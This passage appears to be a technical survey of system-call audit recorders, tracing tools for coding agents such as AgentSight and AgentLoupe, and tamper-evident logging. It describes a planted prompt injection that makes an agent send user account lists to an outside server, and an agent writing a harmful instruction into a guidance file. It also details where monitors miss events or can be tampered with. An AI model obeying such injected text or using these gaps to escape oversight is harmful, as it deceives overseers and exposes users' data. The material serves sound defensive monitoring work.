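eAudit, the recorder that Sekar and colleagues built, uses eBPF probes at the entry and exit of system calls. It needs no changes to the kernel, and the researchers tested it on several recent versions of Ubuntu and Fedora. They avoided LSM hooks because some Linux distributions, including Ubuntu, did not enable them for eBPF by default. As a result, eAudit records the file name a program supplies rather than the file the kernel finds, which leaves it open to the check-to-use race.

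Much of a simple eBPF recorder's overhead comes from handing over events one at a time. On a 12-core machine, putting a message in the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds, and waking the logging process took about 2.9. If every system call required both steps, the recorder would need 3.7 microseconds per call and could handle only about 270,000 calls a second.

eAudit therefore groups events before handing them over. Each processor core has a small buffer of its own, which it can fill without coordinating with other cores. When this buffer holds 100 events, eAudit sends them as one message to a larger buffer that all the cores share. It wakes the logging process after every eight messages. The overhead of handing over each event falls to:

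0.8/100 + 2.9/(100 × 8) ≈ 0.012 microseconds

This is about 300 times less than handing over each event separately. Collecting and copying an event's details takes additional time. In the tests, the logging process used a median of 48 nanoseconds per system call.

Larger groups reduce overhead but keep events in memory for longer, where a crash or an intruder could destroy them. Sekar and colleagues modelled this trade-off with five quantities: the number of cores *N*, the number of events per message *p*, the number of messages between wake-ups *w*, and the times *t*q and *t*s needed to queue a message and wake the logging process. The overhead per event and the maximum number of waiting events are:

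Overhead = (*t*q + *t*s/*w*)/*p*

Waiting events = (*N* + *w*) × *p*

With 12 cores and eAudit's default values, up to 2,000 events could be waiting. If overhead and waiting matter equally, the best choice is the one that minimises their product. The message size *p* cancels out, which leaves:

(*t*q + *t*s/*w*) × (*N* + *w*)

This product is smallest when *w* = √(*N* × *t*s/*t*q), which is about 6.6 for the 12-core machine. The researchers chose eight as the default because values between five and ten performed almost equally well on their machines.

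In practice, fewer events usually wait, because eAudit sends the most important ones to the logging process early. It sends a program start immediately, while reads and writes can wait for a fuller buffer. No event stays in a core's own buffer for more than about 16 milliseconds.

eAudit also makes its records much smaller. It uses one byte for the type of event and stores only the part of the time that changes quickly. An average record on Postmark took up 17 bytes, compared with 175 for sysdig and 850 for Linux Audit. When the researchers padded eAudit's records to about the size of sysdig's, overhead rose sharply on a 12-core workload and eAudit began to lose events.

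### Results on 12 cores and more

Sekar and colleagues ran seven benchmarks on a newer machine with a 12-core Intel i7-12700 processor and 16 GB of memory. eAudit lost no events in any benchmark, including one that made about 17 million system calls a second. Without the grouping, it lost more than half of the events in many of the multi-core tests. Sysdig lost over 95% of events in its worst case.

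They also tested Tracee and Tetragon, another eBPF-based security tool. Both lost around 90% of events on Postmark, compared with about 60% for sysdig. The researchers noted that the developers may never have intended either tool to log every system call. The results are a poor guide to current versions, but they show that using eBPF does not by itself prevent event loss.

The benchmark most like a coding agent's work was compiling the Linux kernel, which spends most of its time on computation and makes relatively few system calls. Sysdig mostly kept up with it. An agent that compiles code or runs ordinary tests may therefore usually cause few losses. The risk of loss is greater when the agent searches a large folder or unpacks many files, because this work is mainly system calls.

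eAudit increased running time by less than 30% on every benchmark except the one that did nothing but read and write. The average was 18% across all seven, or 5.8% without the three that the researchers designed to push system calls to their limit. These are much smaller slowdowns than Linux Audit's, but a user could still notice them.

eAudit can also omit details from events it captures. It records at most 32 arguments and environment variables when a program starts. None of the seven benchmarks reached this limit, but a coding agent might run a compiler with hundreds of file names. The log would then show that the compiler started, but not everything the agent asked it to compile.

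Sekar and colleagues warned that eAudit might need further changes for machines with more than a dozen cores. A newer test in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) supports this. On a virtual machine with 36 cores, eAudit lost between 0% and 4.9% of events, while a recorder built on Linux Audit lost between 31% and 98%. Zhao and colleagues were testing a competing design, but they used the same seven benchmarks as the eAudit study. If eAudit lost 4.9% of events evenly, its log would lack about ten of the 200 helpers' program starts.

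### Making each process store its own events

Most recorders use a single logging process to collect events from every program. If two coding agents share a machine, one agent's demanding test suite could therefore make the recorder lose the other agent's events. Limiting each agent's processor time does not solve this, because the logging process still has to handle events from both.

*Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) identified this lack of separation as a security weakness because a malicious program could use it to hide another program's actions. Giving the logging process more processor time reduces the loss but takes that time from other programs. In the paper's tests, recorders that tried to keep every event slowed three common applications by up to 59.1% on average when another program produced a flood of events.

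Their recorder, NoDrop, makes each thread store its own events. The kernel keeps a separate buffer for every thread. When a buffer fills or the thread exits, the thread pauses its normal work and runs a small piece of logging code. The program continues only after this code has processed the buffer. A program that produces many events therefore slows itself down, and because the buffers are separate, its events can't displace another program's.

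Jiang and colleagues tested NoDrop on physical and virtual machines with 1 to 32 cores, and it lost no events. On the 32-core machines, sysdig lost about 99% of events when one process per core made system calls as fast as it could. NoDrop made applications 6.58% slower on average than unmodified Linux. Postmark took 19% to 31% longer in the four reported configurations where no other program produced a flood of events.

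Sysdig slowed Postmark less than NoDrop did on the 32-core machines, because Postmark used only one core and sysdig could do its logging on another. NoDrop makes a program do its own logging even when other cores are idle. This difference matters less for a test suite that keeps every core busy.

Like K23, NoDrop places its logging code in the memory of the program it observes. It protects this code with memory protection keys and a separate area of memory, among other measures. While the code runs, NoDrop gives it extra privileges and turns off the program's seccomp filters so that the code can write to the log. A mistake in this code could therefore be more serious than one in an ordinary program.

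Jiang and colleagues also tested whether larger buffers would stop the other recorders from losing events. They gave sysdig 768 MB for each core, the most it could use without crashing the system, but it still lost 86% to 88% of events on the 32-core machines. Linux Audit lost more than 99% even with its largest possible queue.

In the eAudit study, by contrast, Linux Audit lost nothing. The workloads differed, since Sekar and colleagues used single-threaded benchmarks, but Linux Audit also lost over 99% on Jiang and colleagues' single-core machines. The waiting time may partly explain the difference. According to Debian's *AUDITCTL(8)*, an administrator can set it to zero, in which case the kernel would not hold programs back when the queue is full. Anyone who relies on Linux Audit should therefore test it with their own settings and workload instead of assuming that it will slow programs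 before it loses events.

### Recording fewer kinds of events

An administrator can avoid much of this overload by recording only some system calls. Slack streamed hundreds of gigabytes of audit data a day from about 5,500 machines, or less than 200 MB from each. Sekar and colleagues estimated that recording everything needed to trace data could produce over 400 GB per machine per day, even with sysdig's more compact logs and an average load one tenth of Postmark's.

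But selecting events in advance can leave out most of an attack. In *Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability*, Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) examined 164 published programs that demonstrate attacks on the Linux kernel. They compared the system calls in each program with seven sets of audit rules, from security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier research.

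The best of the seven rule sets covered an average of 15.4% of the calls. Five of the sets covered none of the calls in more than 40% of the attacks. The programs used 146 different system calls, so adding a few more calls to the rules would not have been enough.

This study measured how much of an attack a log would contain, not the chance of detecting the attack. A record of one unusual program start could alert an investigator, even if the log missed the rest of the attack. Attacks on the kernel are also a small part of what an organisation might want to find in a coding agent's log.

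Gandhi and colleagues also measured the overhead of recording every system call with Linux Audit. It reached 261% for memcached, an in-memory data store. Memcached made more than 66,000 system calls a second on each core, and a 60-second run produced 2.2 GiB of logs. When the researchers discarded each entry as soon as Linux Audit created it, memcached still handled 33% fewer requests than normal. Faster disks alone would therefore not remove the overhead, because creating the text entries also takes a lot of time.

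Their own recorder, OmniLog, creates compact entries and gives each core its own buffer. It logs every system call, with an average overhead of 3.2% on an Arm computer and 3.6% on an x86 one. It also moves each entry into protected memory before the call goes ahead, which helps protect against tampering as well as loss. Protecting that memory requires trusted software that runs with more privileges than the operating system, so OmniLog is harder to install than an eBPF recorder.

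### Operations without a system call of their own

Even a recorder that captures every system call can miss some of what a program does, because some kernel interfaces do not use one call per operation. A program can map a file into its memory with a single call, then read the contents without further calls. With io_uring, another Linux interface, a program places requests in a queue it shares with the kernel. One system call can submit many requests, which kernel threads may carry out later.

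Linux Audit could not record individual io_uring requests through its rules for system calls, so developers extended it in 2021. As Moore describes in *audit,io_uring,io-wq*, the change gives the data structures that Linux Audit needs to the kernel threads that carry out io_uring requests, and adds auditing at the point where the kernel performs each operation. The log identifies these operations with a new type of record.

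Kernel developers can exempt individual operations from this auditing. Moore warns them to take great care that no operation relevant to security is exempt. A recorder that supports io_uring therefore does not necessarily log every operation, and an organisation that needs a complete log has to check which operations its kernel version audits.

The extension also affects the rules an administrator writes. Briggs (2021), in *[PATCH v3 0/7] Add uringop support*, added support for the new records to Linux Audit's tools, along with a separate list of rules for io_uring. A rule that records files opened through ordinary system calls needs a matching rule in that list to cover files opened through io_uring. Recorders that attach only to the entry and exit of system calls also need probes where the kernel carries out the queued operations.

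## Kernel tracing built for coding agents: AgentSight and AgentLoupe

A complete kernel record of the test run would show the 200 helpers, the settings file and the network connection, but not the model response that led to them. Two research tools therefore also record the traffic between the agent and its model. AgentSight, from August 2025, matches responses to the actions they led to afterwards. AgentLoupe, from October 2026, labels processes, files and sockets as the agent's work reaches them.

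### Two streams of events

A coding agent usually connects to its model over TLS, an encryption protocol, so a recorder on the network cannot read the text. AgentSight uses eBPF to hook two functions in the agent's encryption library. `SSL_write` receives each prompt before encryption, and `SSL_read` returns each response after decryption, so the hooks can copy both as plain text.

Other eBPF hooks report program starts and system calls, such as those that open files and network connections. To limit the volume, AgentSight filters these events inside the kernel, keeping only those from the agent's process and its descendants. The 200 helpers are descendants of the agent, so their events pass the filter.

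A background program then joins the two streams. Zheng and colleagues designed it to use three kinds of evidence. It follows the process tree from an action back to the agent, looks for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and searches system call arguments for text from the response, such as a file name, web address or command.

In the running example, the shell starts moments after the response and its arguments include `npm test`, so AgentSight can use both time and text to match it to the right response. Time and text are much less useful for the 200 helpers. If the helpers start evenly over 60 seconds, only about two start in the first 500 milliseconds, and the response never mentions any of them by name. AgentSight has to link the rest through the process tree.

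### When a link points to the wrong response

Suppose an agent program runs two sub-agents, and both ask for `npm test` within a tenth of a second of each other. The two shells have the same parent, the same command and almost the same start time, so none of the three kinds of evidence distinguishes them. Zheng and colleagues write that the three together "definitively establish causal relationships", but they don't report how often a link was wrong.

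*ExecWeave* (Wong and Chen, 2026) describes a more cautious tool, which links a command to a process only if it finds exactly one compatible process within a time window, three seconds by default. It marks every such link as inferred, not causal. In tests on constructed events, requiring a single match avoided false links that appeared when the tool had to choose the nearest process.

The rule could still fail if the recorder missed the true process and recorded only one similar process. Wong and Chen call this false uniqueness. With the two sub-agents, a recorder that missed one shell could link both commands to the other shell. Wong and Chen argue that a false link can be more damaging than an admitted gap, because it can lead people to blame one agent for what another did.

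### A hidden instruction in a web page

Zheng and colleagues tested AgentSight on an indirect prompt injection, an attack that reaches an agent through something it reads. They asked an agent to download and build a C project. The project's README directed the agent to a web page, where hidden instructions made the agent read the machine's list of user accounts and send the list to an outside server.

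AgentSight recorded the attack from the first request for the page to the final transfer. It merged 521 events into 37 and passed them to a second language model, which gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the agent's actions as inconsistent with its task.

A trace that is 93% shorter is easier to review, but Zheng and colleagues don't report what the merging removed or how the same build scored without the attack. The case shows that AgentSight can expose this kind of attack, but one planted attack can't establish how many such attacks it would miss or how often it would raise a false alarm.

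AgentSight also helped find wasted work. In one case, an agent kept repeating a web search with the same incorrect arguments. In another, 3,153 merged events from a team of six agents showed that some of the agents were waiting for each other because of locked files.

### Can an action go unobserved?

Zheng and colleagues claim that monitoring at the kernel ensures that "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". However, AgentSight's process-tree filter is designed to exclude some of an agent's effects. AgentSight discards file changes made by a database that was already running, even when the agent's tests caused them, because the database process does not descend from the agent.

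Users can narrow the record further. *AgentSight Collector*, a guide from eunomia-bpf, the open-source project behind the tool, lists filters for a process's name and minimum running time. One example sets the minimum to 1,000 milliseconds, which would exclude all 200 helpers.

The claim also depends on AgentSight being able to attach its kernel hooks, which requires administrator rights. If it can't, the tool's live view falls back to process snapshots and the agent's own session files, according to Zheng and colleagues. Anyone relying on this view needs to know whether it came from the kernel hooks or from the fallback sources.

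Wong and Chen measured how much snapshots can miss. In 30 trials with a process that lasted about 16 milliseconds, their collector found it 18 times with snapshots every 20 milliseconds and never with snapshots every 500 milliseconds. The formula from the section on snapshots predicts about 25 detections at the shorter interval, but scheduling delays can lengthen the actual time between snapshots. The collector, which also watched for file changes, made three test workloads take 62% to 409% longer.

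AgentSight records model traffic through encryption hooks inside the agent program, which its vendor can change at any time. Zheng and colleagues call their boundaries stable because system calls and network protocols change slowly, but that reason does not cover these hooks. *Reverse Engineering Claude Code's SSL Traffic with eBPF* (eunomia-bpf, 2026) describes a failure with Claude Code 2.1.39. That version had its encryption library built in, without the function names AgentSight used to find where to attach its hooks, so AgentSight reported an error and attached none.

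AgentSight's `record` command now finds built-in libraries automatically, but the tool still can't capture Cursor's model traffic through eBPF. Instead, it reads Cursor's local session files, which don't provide evidence independent of the agent program.

### What "tamper-proof" assumes

Zheng and colleagues also describe the boundaries as "tamper-proof" because an ordinary program cannot change a hook in the kernel. That description holds only if the agent has no administrator rights and the kernel is secure. They report no test against an agent that tries to interfere with the recorder.

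*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) states its assumptions more fully. Its tool, Argus, uses eBPF to stop harmful actions as well as observe them. The paper assumes that the kernel, the eBPF programs and their stored data, and a background program installed by an administrator can be trusted. That program runs under a separate user account and outside the agent's process tree.

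AgentSight's `record` command provides some of this separation by running the agent as an ordinary user and giving extra rights only to the probes. By default, however, it saves the finished record in the current directory, which may be the agent's project, and secure hooks do not protect that file.

In 2025, Zheng and colleagues labelled the monitoring "Tamper-proof" on the project's website. Their documentation from August 2026 instead describes kernel events as "independent of app logging", a weaker claim that is easier to defend.

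### Labels that follow the agent's work

Bao and colleagues designed AgentLoupe to link actions that occur outside the agent's process tree or long after the agent has finished. It hooks the same two encryption functions as AgentSight. When its kernel code recognises a new, independent prompt from keywords near the start of the message, it gives the sending thread a numbered label. It then passes the label on as follows:

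1. A new process inherits its parent's label.
2. When a labelled process writes to a file, the file gets that label.
3. A process that later opens or runs the file gets the file's label.
4. When a labelled process connects or sends data through a socket, the socket gets the label. A process that receives the data gets it too.

AgentLoupe adds the label to each record, so an investigator can group records by that number instead of comparing times and text. It keeps the labels in eBPF tables inside the kernel and does not change the files. It also hooks the calls that copy or reassign file descriptors, the kind of call Janus's developers overlooked.

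Without limits, a long session could gather everything under one label. AgentLoupe therefore starts a new label for each independent prompt and records any connection to the previous one. It does not let an older label replace a newer one, and it blocks labels from other sessions. When it blocks a label, it still logs the connection, so an investigator can see that one piece of work may have influenced another.

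### Work that runs after the agent has finished

In Bao and colleagues' main case study, an agent writes a script and schedules it. An hour later, the operating system's scheduler runs the script, which opens a network connection. AgentSight's filter would exclude the scheduler because it does not descend from the agent. The hour's delay is also far longer than the 500-millisecond window.

AgentLoupe labelled the script when the agent wrote it. When the scheduler's process opened and ran the files, the label passed to that process and then to the network connection. The resulting 165 log entries linked the user's request to the network connection an hour later.

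In the other case study, the agent in one session wrote a harmful instruction into a file that coding agents read for guidance, and the agent in a later session followed it. AgentLoupe recorded 126 entries and used the file's label to connect the two sessions.

Bao and colleagues say that AgentSight cannot make either connection. This follows from its design, but they leave a comparison of the tools on such cases to future work. These two case studies are the only evidence that AgentLoupe's links are useful. In both, a second language model rated the threat at level 5, with confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. Bao and colleagues have not measured how often such ratings are correct.

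Long delays also occur in ordinary work. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 coding-agent sessions from one developer's computer and found 24 pairs in which one session read a file that the other had written. The median time between writing a file and reading it was 8.8 days. A rule linking sessions that started within ten minutes of another's end found only six of these pairs. *Soei* matched files by path, so some links could be false if another program overwrote a file in between.

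A label has to last that long to be useful, and a developer could easily restart a laptop within 8.8 days. AgentLoupe keeps its tables in memory, and Bao and colleagues do not describe a way to restore them after a restart. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this problem in a similar tool that labels processes and files. Its file labels disappear when the machine restarts, and can also disappear when the kernel runs short of memory.

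### Labelling too much and too little

A label can spread to processes that have little to do with the agent. Suppose the test run adds a line to a shared log file that five programs open. If each of them writes two files, and five more programs open each file, the label reaches 50 more processes. Another round adds 500. Nearly everything on the machine might soon have the label, and an investigator would then learn very little from it.

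AgentLoupe passes on a label when a process opens a file, even if the process reads nothing from it. Agent-Warden avoids this false link by passing on the label only after the process has read some data. However, it passes a label from a finished process to its parent, whether or not the parent used the result. If the original parent has already exited, the label may go to systemd, the program that starts many of a Linux machine's services. Services that systemd started later would then inherit the label.

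AgentLoupe lets users reduce this spread by setting an expiry time for labels or listing items to ignore. These settings can also remove real links. With a one-week expiry time, for example, a label would disappear before at least half of the file reuse that Khan and K S found.

Labels can also fail to reach processes that should have them. Cui and colleagues say that Agent-Warden does not follow data through memory-mapped files or io_uring, and they plan to add tracking for pipes and shared memory. Bao and colleagues do not list memory-mapped files or io_uring among AgentLoupe's hooks. If a test passes data by a route without a hook, the receiving process may have no label. If AgentLoupe fails to recognise the prompt, there is no new label to pass on.

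Bao and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how often AgentLoupe adds a label wrongly or misses one. To do so, they would need test runs in which they already know every true link. Cui and colleagues repeated one scripted chain of events 30 times for each of two versions of Agent-Warden on two kinds of machine. The tool found every expected link each time, so it works consistently on that chain, but the test did not measure how many false links it would add during ordinary work.

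### The test run in both records

Each AgentSight event has a time, the stream it came from, a process ID, the program's name and further details. AgentLoupe writes each record as one line of JSON, including the label. The table shows what each tool should record for the running example if its hooks work and it loses no events. The table also adds a report program to the example, which runs outside the agent's process tree and opens the test results an hour later. The label number, 17, is made up.

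| Event | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks for `npm test` | Text of the response | Text of the response, label 17 |
| The shell starts | Program start, linked by ancestry, time and text | Program start, label 17 |
| The 200 helpers run | Starts and exits, linked by ancestry | Creations and program starts, label 17 |
| The test runner opens the settings file | File name, linked by ancestry | File access, label 17 |
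| The test runner opens a network connection | Connection, linked by ancestry | Connection, label 17 |
| The report program opens the test results | No entry | File access, label 17 |

AgentSight can show that a helper ran for only 20 milliseconds. Bao and colleagues do not list process exits among the events that AgentLoupe records, so its log may not show how long each helper ran.

If the agent had edited the settings file during an earlier request, the file might already have label 12. AgentLoupe would keep label 17 on the test runner but record the connection to label 12. That could help a developer find out why a setting had changed.

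A label may cover more than one model response. In the scheduled-script case, five interactions with the model belonged to a single chain. If the agent ran `npm test` three times while working on the same request, all three runs could have label 17. An investigator would still need the times and the process tree to match each run to a response.

### Overhead on coding tasks

Both teams measured how much their tools slowed Claude Code on three similar tasks. Zheng and colleagues ran each task three times with AgentSight and three times without it. Bao and colleagues averaged five runs on a four-core machine, where they also tested AgentSight and a version of AgentLoupe that did not pass on labels.

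| Task | AgentSight, original tests | AgentSight, Bao's machine | AgentLoupe without passing on labels | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling a project | 0.4% | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Zheng and colleagues advertise an overhead of less than 3%. Their average was 2.9%, but two of their three tasks exceeded 3%. Their documentation calls the figure "CPU overhead", but the paper reports how long the tasks took, not how much processor time AgentSight used.

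Small differences in the table may be due to chance. An agent can take a different number of steps each time it does the same task, and neither paper reports how much individual runs varied. The negative figure does not mean recording made compilation faster. In the original tests, AgentSight added 0.3 seconds to a 92-second compilation.

Passing on labels seems to account for most of AgentLoupe's overhead. Compilation took 24.8 seconds with the full tool and 23.0 seconds with label passing switched off, the same as with no recorder. An extra 1.8 seconds would be reasonable for most developers if accurate labels let them trace work that runs after the agent has finished.

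Neither paper reports an event-loss rate. The eAudit experiments showed that a recorder can appear fast because it drops events, so these overheads do not show that either log is complete. AgentSight's filter leaves it fewer events to handle, but neither paper compares its log with an independent count of what the programs did.

Losing the record of a process's creation could affect the two tools differently. AgentLoupe passes on labels inside the kernel, so the process's later actions should still have the right label. AgentSight's background program rebuilds the process tree from the events it receives, so it might be unable to link that process, or anything it started, to the shell command.

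## Protecting the record after capture: WinSeal and Nitro

A recorder can capture every event in the test run and still lose the evidence, because each new record waits in memory before it reaches storage that an intruder can't change. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) showed that this delay matters in practice, even when the storage is secure.

### Why records wait

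Recorders hold records and store them in batches because storing them one at a time is slow. In *HARDLOG*, Ahmad, Lee and Peinado timed writes to a fast solid-state drive. A single 512-byte block took 19.4 microseconds, while 2,000 blocks sent together took 535 microseconds, or about 0.27 microseconds each.

In the earlier burst example, the 200 helpers made 20,000 system calls within a tenth of a second. If each record filled one block, writing them separately would take about 0.39 seconds. Writing them in groups of 2,000 would take about 5 milliseconds, but the first record in each group would not be written until the last had arrived.

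This wait is the tamper window. At 200,000 records a second, a 15-millisecond window contains 3,000 records, and a one-second window contains all 20,000 records from the burst.

Tamper prevention means quickly moving records to a place where an intruder can't alter them, such as a server that accepts new records but doesn't allow changes to old ones. Tamper detection attaches a cryptographic tag to the records so that an auditor can tell whether somebody has altered them.

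Detecting tampering doesn't preserve the evidence. If an intruder deletes the log, the auditor learns that records are missing but not what the intruder did. Mishra and Sekar, in *Sealing the Window*, point out that investigators must then assume the worst about everything on the machine. They see deterrence as the main benefit of detection, since an intruder who wants to stay hidden may prefer to leave the log alone.

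### Three records and three keys

Suppose a recorder makes three records of the test run:

1. The shell starts `npm test`.
2. The test runner opens the settings file.
3. The test runner opens a network connection.

For each record, the recorder computes an authentication tag, a short number that depends on the record's contents and a secret key. If someone changes the record, the old tag no longer matches, and nobody can compute the right tag without the key. A random guess at a 64-bit tag has one chance in 2⁶⁴, or about 18 billion billion, of being correct.

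Using the same key for every record would be unsafe, because an intruder who took over the kernel could read it and make valid tags for false versions of old records. KennyLoggings, the recorder that Paccagnella and colleagues built, therefore uses a fresh key each time. It derives each key from the one before with a function *H* that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse:

K₂ = *H*(K₁), K₃ = *H*(K₂), K₄ = *H*(K₃)

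After tagging record 1 with K₁, the recorder erases K₁ and uses K₂ for the next record. An intruder who takes over after record 3 can find K₄ and calculate later keys, but can't recover the first three keys. This property is called forward security. The auditor has a copy of K₁ on another machine and can recompute every key from it.

The table shows what the auditor learns if something goes wrong, assuming that the log ends after these events.

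| What happens | What the auditor finds | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes record 2 | Tag 2 doesn't match, but tags 1 and 3 do | Record 2 is unreliable, and its original contents are lost |
| Someone removes record 2 | The numbers go from 1 to 3 | One record is missing |
| Someone cuts record 3 from the end | Records 1 and 2 match their tags | Nothing, without other evidence of record 3 |
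| The recorder never captures the network connection | Records 1 and 2 match their tags | Nothing |

Renumbering record 3 as 2 would not hide the removal, because the auditor would check it with K₂ and the tag would not match. But a gap in the numbers doesn't prove tampering, because a recorder can drop numbered records under heavy load and a crash can erase those still in memory. Ahmad and colleagues criticise detection systems for raising false alarms after ordinary crashes.

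A cut at the end is harder to detect because the shorter log is still consistent. If record 3 is removed and the machine keeps recording, the next record will be numbered 4, which reveals the gap. If it records nothing more, the log looks as if the machine stopped after record 2. One remedy, mentioned in *Faster Yet Safer* by Hoang, Wu and Yuan, is to have the machine sign a known message immediately before an audit. The number and key for that message then show how many records should come before it.

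Their own system, QuickLog2, combines all the tags into one. It uses an operation called XOR (⊕), which compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever they differ. With tags shortened to four bits, the three records might give:

0110 ⊕ 1011 ⊕ 0001 = 1100

QuickLog2 keeps only the result, 1100. If someone removes record 3, the auditor calculates 0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101 from the other two, which doesn't match 1100. An intruder can't correct the combined tag without the tag for record 3, and the recorder has already discarded that tag and its key. However, a mismatch doesn't show which record changed.

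None of these methods can reveal an event that the recorder never captured, because that event has no number, key or tag. If the recorder misses the network connection, the next event becomes record 3, and the log still passes verification.

Some systems protect records in batches instead. Ghaf's *Forward Secure Sealing* describes a system that seals its audit logs at regular intervals with a key that changes over time. This needs fewer cryptographic operations than tagging each record, but leaves the newest records unsealed until the interval ends.

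### The overhead of signing every record

KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 both sign each record inside the kernel as soon as it is created. Paccagnella and colleagues measured an overhead of 8% to 11% for KennyLoggings on applications that produced many log entries. QuickLog2 signs a 256-byte message in 205 nanoseconds, compared with 362 for KennyLoggings.

Mishra and Sekar found far higher overheads under heavier loads. With one processor core in use, the two systems made benchmarks take 6 to 10 times as long on average. With eight cores, the overhead reached about 3,000%, which would turn one minute of work into about half an hour. Overheads were around 10% with lighter workloads like those in the original papers, so the disagreement is mainly about how heavily to load a machine during a test.

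The main cause is that both systems sign records one at a time, so processor cores have to wait for each other. They also require changes to the Linux kernel, and Mishra and Sekar could run each only on a single old kernel version. WinSeal and Nitro avoid both problems by letting the cores sign in parallel and using eBPF.

### WinSeal: a shorter wait and a remote server

Mishra and Sekar built WinSeal on eAudit, the recorder that groups events in a small buffer for each core before handing them over. WinSeal sends its records over an encrypted connection to a remote server, which lets the machine add records but not change or remove them. Even an intruder with full control of the machine can't alter records the server has already received.

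eAudit's tamper window was unexpectedly long on an idle machine, which was discovered by accident when a script failed to start a benchmark. The median window was 75 milliseconds under heavy load. Under light load, it was about 7 seconds, and some measurements approached 100 seconds.

eAudit is supposed to empty each core's buffer after about 16 milliseconds. However, a core checks only its own buffer, and only when a program running on it makes a system call. If the core goes idle, its last records stay in the buffer. Linux Audit and sysdig had the opposite problem, with windows of 1 to 10 seconds under heavy load and shorter ones when the machine was quiet.

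eAudit's delay could easily affect a coding agent. When the test run ends and the agent waits for its model to respond, most cores may have little to do. Program starts would already have left the buffers, because eAudit sends them immediately, but the final file reads and writes could remain there for seconds.

WinSeal lets active cores empty the buffers of idle ones. Each time a program makes a system call, the core running it also checks another core's buffer, rotating through the cores in turn. If there are too few system calls for this to work, a background program triggers a check of all the buffers about every 2 milliseconds.

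With this method, the tamper window was typically 0.7 to 5 milliseconds and peaked below 10 milliseconds under heavy load. Mishra and Sekar timed published attacks that gain administrator rights, and the fastest took 8 milliseconds. WinSeal's window was shorter than that at least 90% of the time, but the researchers acknowledge that faster attacks may exist.

Total overhead averaged 9.5%, including the 8.4% that eAudit already adds, and rose to 15% with tamper detection on. These averages come from four demanding benchmarks that made about 250,000 to 1.27 million system calls a second.

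Detection matters most when the network is unreliable. If a developer's laptop loses its connection for ten minutes, WinSeal must store the records locally, and an intruder could delete any of them during that time. The tags would reveal the deletion but could not restore the records.

WinSeal gives each record a unique sequence number and a matching key so that the cores can work in parallel. A core collects the key, erases the stored copy and computes the tag without waiting for the other cores. If the recorder drops record 2, the auditor can still verify record 3. In KennyLoggings and QuickLog2, one lost record makes verification fail for every record after it.

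WinSeal starts a new series of keys every 65,536 records. It writes the secret for the next series to the log, and the secret normally reaches the remote server well before WinSeal needs it. At 200,000 records a second, a series lasts about a third of a second, far longer than the tamper window. During a network outage, WinSeal doesn't switch to a new secret until the server has confirmed storing it.

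### Nitro: signing on each core

Zhao and colleagues presented Nitro in October 2025. It gives each core its own key and combined tag, so no core has to wait for another. Each core needs 48 bytes of secret data, whereas KennyLoggings keeps 3.2 MB of prepared keys in kernel memory.

From time to time, Nitro encrypts the current combined tag and saves it with the log. The encryption prevents an intruder from shortening the log and reusing an old tag. The saved tags also help an auditor find which part of a damaged log is still reliable. For example, if a core saves tags after records 1,000 and 2,000, and someone changes record 1,500, the auditor can confirm the first 1,000 records but not the 500 after them.

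In the tests where eAudit lost at most 4.9% of events, QuickLog2 lost 31% to 98% and Nitro lost 0% to 2.2%. Zhao and colleagues also added signing to eAudit without redesigning it, and this version lost 10% to 52%. The table shows three of the seven benchmarks.

| Workload | QuickLog2 | eAudit with signing added | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a tiny program repeatedly | 90% | 30% | 0.1% |
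| Compiling the Linux kernel | 31% | 10% | 0% |
| Reading and writing continuously | 98% | 52% | 2.2% |

At QuickLog2's loss rate for the first workload, the log would contain only about 20 of the 200 helpers' program starts. Nitro would probably keep them all, but even a small loss could cause trouble because Mishra and Sekar say that Nitro, unlike WinSeal, doesn't tolerate dropped records.

Nitro reduces its overhead partly by keeping records in memory for longer. It moves them to a shared buffer every 200 milliseconds and to the logging program every second. Zhao and colleagues consider this safe because the records are already cryptographically protected, so where they are stored doesn't affect whether tampering is detected. An intruder can still delete them from memory or the local disk.

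Nitro's guarantee assumes that the machine and the auditor share a secret before any attack begins. It also assumes that the intruder starts without administrator rights and cannot read secrets in kernel memory until gaining those rights. Nitro must have time to sign the records of the attack before the intruder takes control, and the keys Nitro overwrites must be unrecoverable.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether Nitro could detect changes to records from two known attacks, repeating each test 20 times. It detected the changes and identified the unaltered records every time, but in these tests it saved an encrypted tag for every record. Zhao and colleagues intend Nitro to save tags less often in normal use, and an auditor might then recover fewer records.

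A variant called Nitro-R leaves out repeated events before signing. If a process makes the same system call with the same arguments twice within a second, the log contains only the first. This removed about 88% of records in the demanding benchmarks. The remaining records still pass verification, so an auditor can't use the tags to work out how many times a repeated event occurred.

### No direct comparison yet

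Neither team tested WinSeal and Nitro side by side. Mishra and Sekar put the overhead at 15% for WinSeal with detection and 6% for Nitro, and say Nitro's tamper window is a thousand times longer. The difference in windows is clear from the designs, since Nitro holds records for about a second.

The reported overheads don't show which system would slow a coding agent less. Mishra and Sekar measured how much longer their benchmarks took to run, while Zhao and colleagues measured extra processor time. The two teams also used different machines and mostly different benchmarks.

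The case for WinSeal is stronger for an organisation with a reliable network, because an investigator can still read most of the records after a break-in. Nitro's published results are more useful for judging event loss, which the WinSeal experiments did not focus on.

### Hardware that the operating system can't overwrite

Some designs use extra hardware to protect records from a compromised operating system. Ahmad and colleagues built HardLog, which sends records to a small separate computer that accepts new ones but won't change old ones. An administrator can retrieve or delete the logs through an encrypted connection. The prototype cost $120 and connected to the monitored machine by USB.

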